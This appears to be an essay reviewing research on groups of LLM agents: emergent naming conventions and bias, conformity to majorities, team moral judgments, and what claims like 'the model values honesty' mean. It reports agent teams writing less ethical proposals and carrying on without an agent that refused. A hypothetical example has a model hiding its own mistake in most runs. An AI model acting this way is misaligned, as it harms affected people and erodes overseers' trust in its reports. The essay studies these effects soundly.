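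The test also doesn't show whether an agent has intentions in a stronger sense. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes Velasquez's objection to corporate intentions. Velasquez argues that people have intrinsic intentions because they have conscious minds, while a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. A company at least has employees with intrinsic intentions, but it is unclear whether the members of a team of AI agents have them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish "as-if" descriptions of a single AI system's goals from claims that it really has intentions.

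Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency, but it may be enough for many practical purposes. Someone deciding whether to let the planner, coder and reviewer work overnight needs to know whether they will skip tests to save time, and can find that out without knowing whether anything in the system is conscious.

### Do agents keep their values in a group?

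Developers mostly test language models one at a time. If a model shows no preference between two options in those tests, we might expect a group of its copies to have none either. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this expectation with a game in which agents have to agree on a name.

In each round, two of 24 agents meet at random and each picks a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger group. All 24 agents are copies of one model, and the researchers tried four models. With ten letters to choose from, the group eventually agreed on one letter with every model. For three of the four models, this took at most about 360 meetings, or 30 per agent.

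The group agrees because each agent tries to match its current partner. This agreement is not a common attitude, since the agents don't know that there is a group. It also doesn't show that the group is an agent.

To look for bias, the researchers used just two letters, Q and M. They recorded the first choices of agents with no memory of earlier meetings, 10,000 times for three of the models and 5,000 times for the fourth. No model had a statistically significant preference. But when agents played the game in groups, each model's groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

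The bias comes from how agents respond to their experience. The figures below are for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta.

| Meeting | Share of agents choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

By the third meeting, the agents no longer treated the two letters alike. Among agents that had failed to match twice, those whose partners had shown M and then Q switched to Q 45% of the time, while those whose partners had shown Q and then M switched to M 85% of the time. As M became more common, agents matched on it more often and then kept using it.

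So the individual agents were unbiased only on their first move. A single agent already favors M after certain histories, and a test without any history couldn't reveal this. That makes the result less mysterious than "unbiased agents form a biased group" suggests, but just as important for anyone who relies on single-agent tests.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about such games during training. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful move as the best strategy. If a model has this information, it is less surprising that its copies reach agreement. But the information doesn't explain why they agree on M instead of Q. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*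 (2025) makes the related point that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models.

### Size and majorities

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used 11 pairs of words and another four models. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had and sometimes reversed it. Single agents running a version of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

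Larger groups were more predictable. Once a group was big enough, it always settled on the same word if it settled at all. Two agents were enough for one combination of model and word pair, but another needed about 10,000. So a test with five agents may not show what 500 will do.

Agents also follow majorities when they have no reason to coordinate. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, including "globalism" and "nationalism" but also "cats" and "dogs". In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw what all the others supported and chose a side. The chance that it chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

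P = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1).

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how far they lean towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

An invented example with β = 2 shows how a group can get stuck on the side its agents lean against.

| Current support for the first opinion | Chance that an agent chooses it if h = 0.1 | Chance if h = 0.3 |
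|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |

In an evenly split group, agents tend to choose the first opinion in both cases, so it wins. If support starts at 10%, the lean makes a difference. With h = 0.1, each agent that reconsiders has only a 6% chance of choosing the first opinion, so support falls further. With h = 0.3, the chance is 12%, so support grows and the first opinion eventually wins. A group can get stuck only if β is more than 1 and the size of h is less than

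√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 when β = 2.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for the version of ChatGPT the researchers tested. They then started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that changed.

De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but the term means only that the group ends up opposing its own usual preference. The result need not be harmful, as the example of cats and dogs shows. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, and they might be harder to sway if they could hear arguments or remember their own earlier views.

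### Moral judgments and harmful work

Discussion can change answers too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to harm one person for the sake of others. Each model answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the case for six rounds.

When the harm was direct, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. All six models changed in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. Some of the effect may come from extra reasoning rather than from being in a group, since the agents that answered alone didn't go through six rounds.

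Shen and colleagues' experiments come closer to the planner, coder and reviewer. They compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which doing what is best for business conflicts with behaving well. Two were software tasks, in one of which agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as sending a patient home. In the other ten, a team of AI consultants with different roles wrote a business proposal, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits.

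On average, teams did better than single agents at the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the researchers scored ethics from 1 to 7 using principles from Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got high ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also scored the single agents higher.

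The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents working on a small part of a task often lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task. And when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The refusing agent kept its values, but they no longer affected the proposal. This is some evidence for a corporate reading of "the team wants to complete the proposal", because the team got around an obstacle to that goal.

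Adding a reviewer may not close the gap, since simple review steps didn't close it in these experiments. But the researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how large the gap would be in ordinary work. The researchers also don't claim that every model has this gap.

The mix of values in a group can also matter. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes a simulated community of agents that communicate and compete for resources. The study varied how common particular values were among the agents and found that some values strongly affected what happened to the community, including whether it collapsed.

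### Can we predict the group from its members?

Single-agent tests can still be useful. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used measurements of a single agent to predict how posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post, then decides whether to share it. To measure the single agent's behavior, the researchers prompted the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared it.

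An agent almost never shared a post if 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. If 20 of 100 had, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, even though the proportion was the same. Predictions based only on the proportion were often wrong, while those that also used the number of accounts closely matched the full simulations.

The close match partly results from the design. The agents had no memory and based each decision only on the post and two numbers, and the researchers had measured how the model responds to all three. The planner, coder and reviewer exchange long messages, so nobody could test every situation they might meet. But we can still test each agent in situations like those it will face in the team. For example, to find out whether the reviewer will insist on tests, we should ask it after the planner and coder have both said the work is urgent.

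### "The model values honesty"

The same question comes up with a single model used in many separate conversations, or runs. Each run starts from the same trained model but responds to different text, and most systems add some randomness to the output. We can therefore treat the runs as a population, so that "the model values honesty" summarises how they turn out, much as "New Yorkers like bagels" summarises people's tastes.

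Suppose we test a model 100 times in each of three situations.

| Situation | Honest answers |
|---|---|
| A user asks a factual question | 98 of 100 |
| The honest answer will upset the user | 80 of 100 |
| The model can hide its own mistake | 40 of 100 |

Across these tests, 73% of answers are honest. If 90% of real conversations are of the first kind, 8% of the second and 2% of the third, about 95% of answers in real use are honest. Both figures are correct, but to predict whether the coder will admit that it broke something, we need the 40% figure. If situations are a natural way to divide the runs, "the model values honesty" also fails Cohen's requirement that a generic hold in every part of the group.

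Someone at the company that made the model may instead use the sentence to mean that honesty is part of how the company trained the model to behave. This is like saying that liking bagels is part of being a real New Yorker. On that reading, a few dishonest runs don't make the sentence false. But a user who hears it will probably take it as a prediction.

Even the 40% could mean two different things. The model might answer each prompt honestly 40% of the time, or it might always be honest on 40% of the prompts and never on the rest. We can tell these cases apart by giving the model each prompt many times. Such cases are hard to tell apart in people, because we can't put someone in exactly the same situation twice.

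An average can make agents look indifferent when each one strongly favors one option. In Ashery and colleagues' data, Llama agents chose M 48.7% of the time in their second meeting. Each agent had one of four possible histories, and with any of these histories it chose one particular letter at least 95% of the time. The average was close to half only because some histories led to Q and others to M.

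### How stable are the answers?

When a model faces the same situation repeatedly, the share of runs that give each answer can be quite stable. De Marzo and colleagues varied the randomness in two models' output and found no significant difference in how the agents responded to majorities. They also tried five wordings of the instructions on three models, with similar results. Each check covered only three pairs of opinions. Baumann and Starnini's predictions worked because the model's answers to a given prompt had the same distribution in the simulations as in the earlier measurements.

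Changes in the situation can make a much larger difference. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, when one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was about gun rights and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the other three posts. Preferences can also depend on the options offered. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, so a test offering only Q and M would not have shown their strongest preference.

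These findings are compatible because the first concerns repetitions of the same situation and the second concerns different situations. A developer who repeats one honesty test 10,000 times will get a precise figure for that test but learn little about others. It would usually be better to run 100 tests in each of 100 situations, chosen to resemble the ones in which people will use the model. None of these stability checks measured honesty, and they used models older or smaller than the best current ones, so today's figures may differ.

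Runs of one model also differ from a population of people in that they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of serious faults in code, and we add a second reviewer that also misses 10%. If they make mistakes independently, both will miss only 1% of the faults. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, the pair still misses 10%, and their agreement gives us no more evidence than one reviewer's verdict would.
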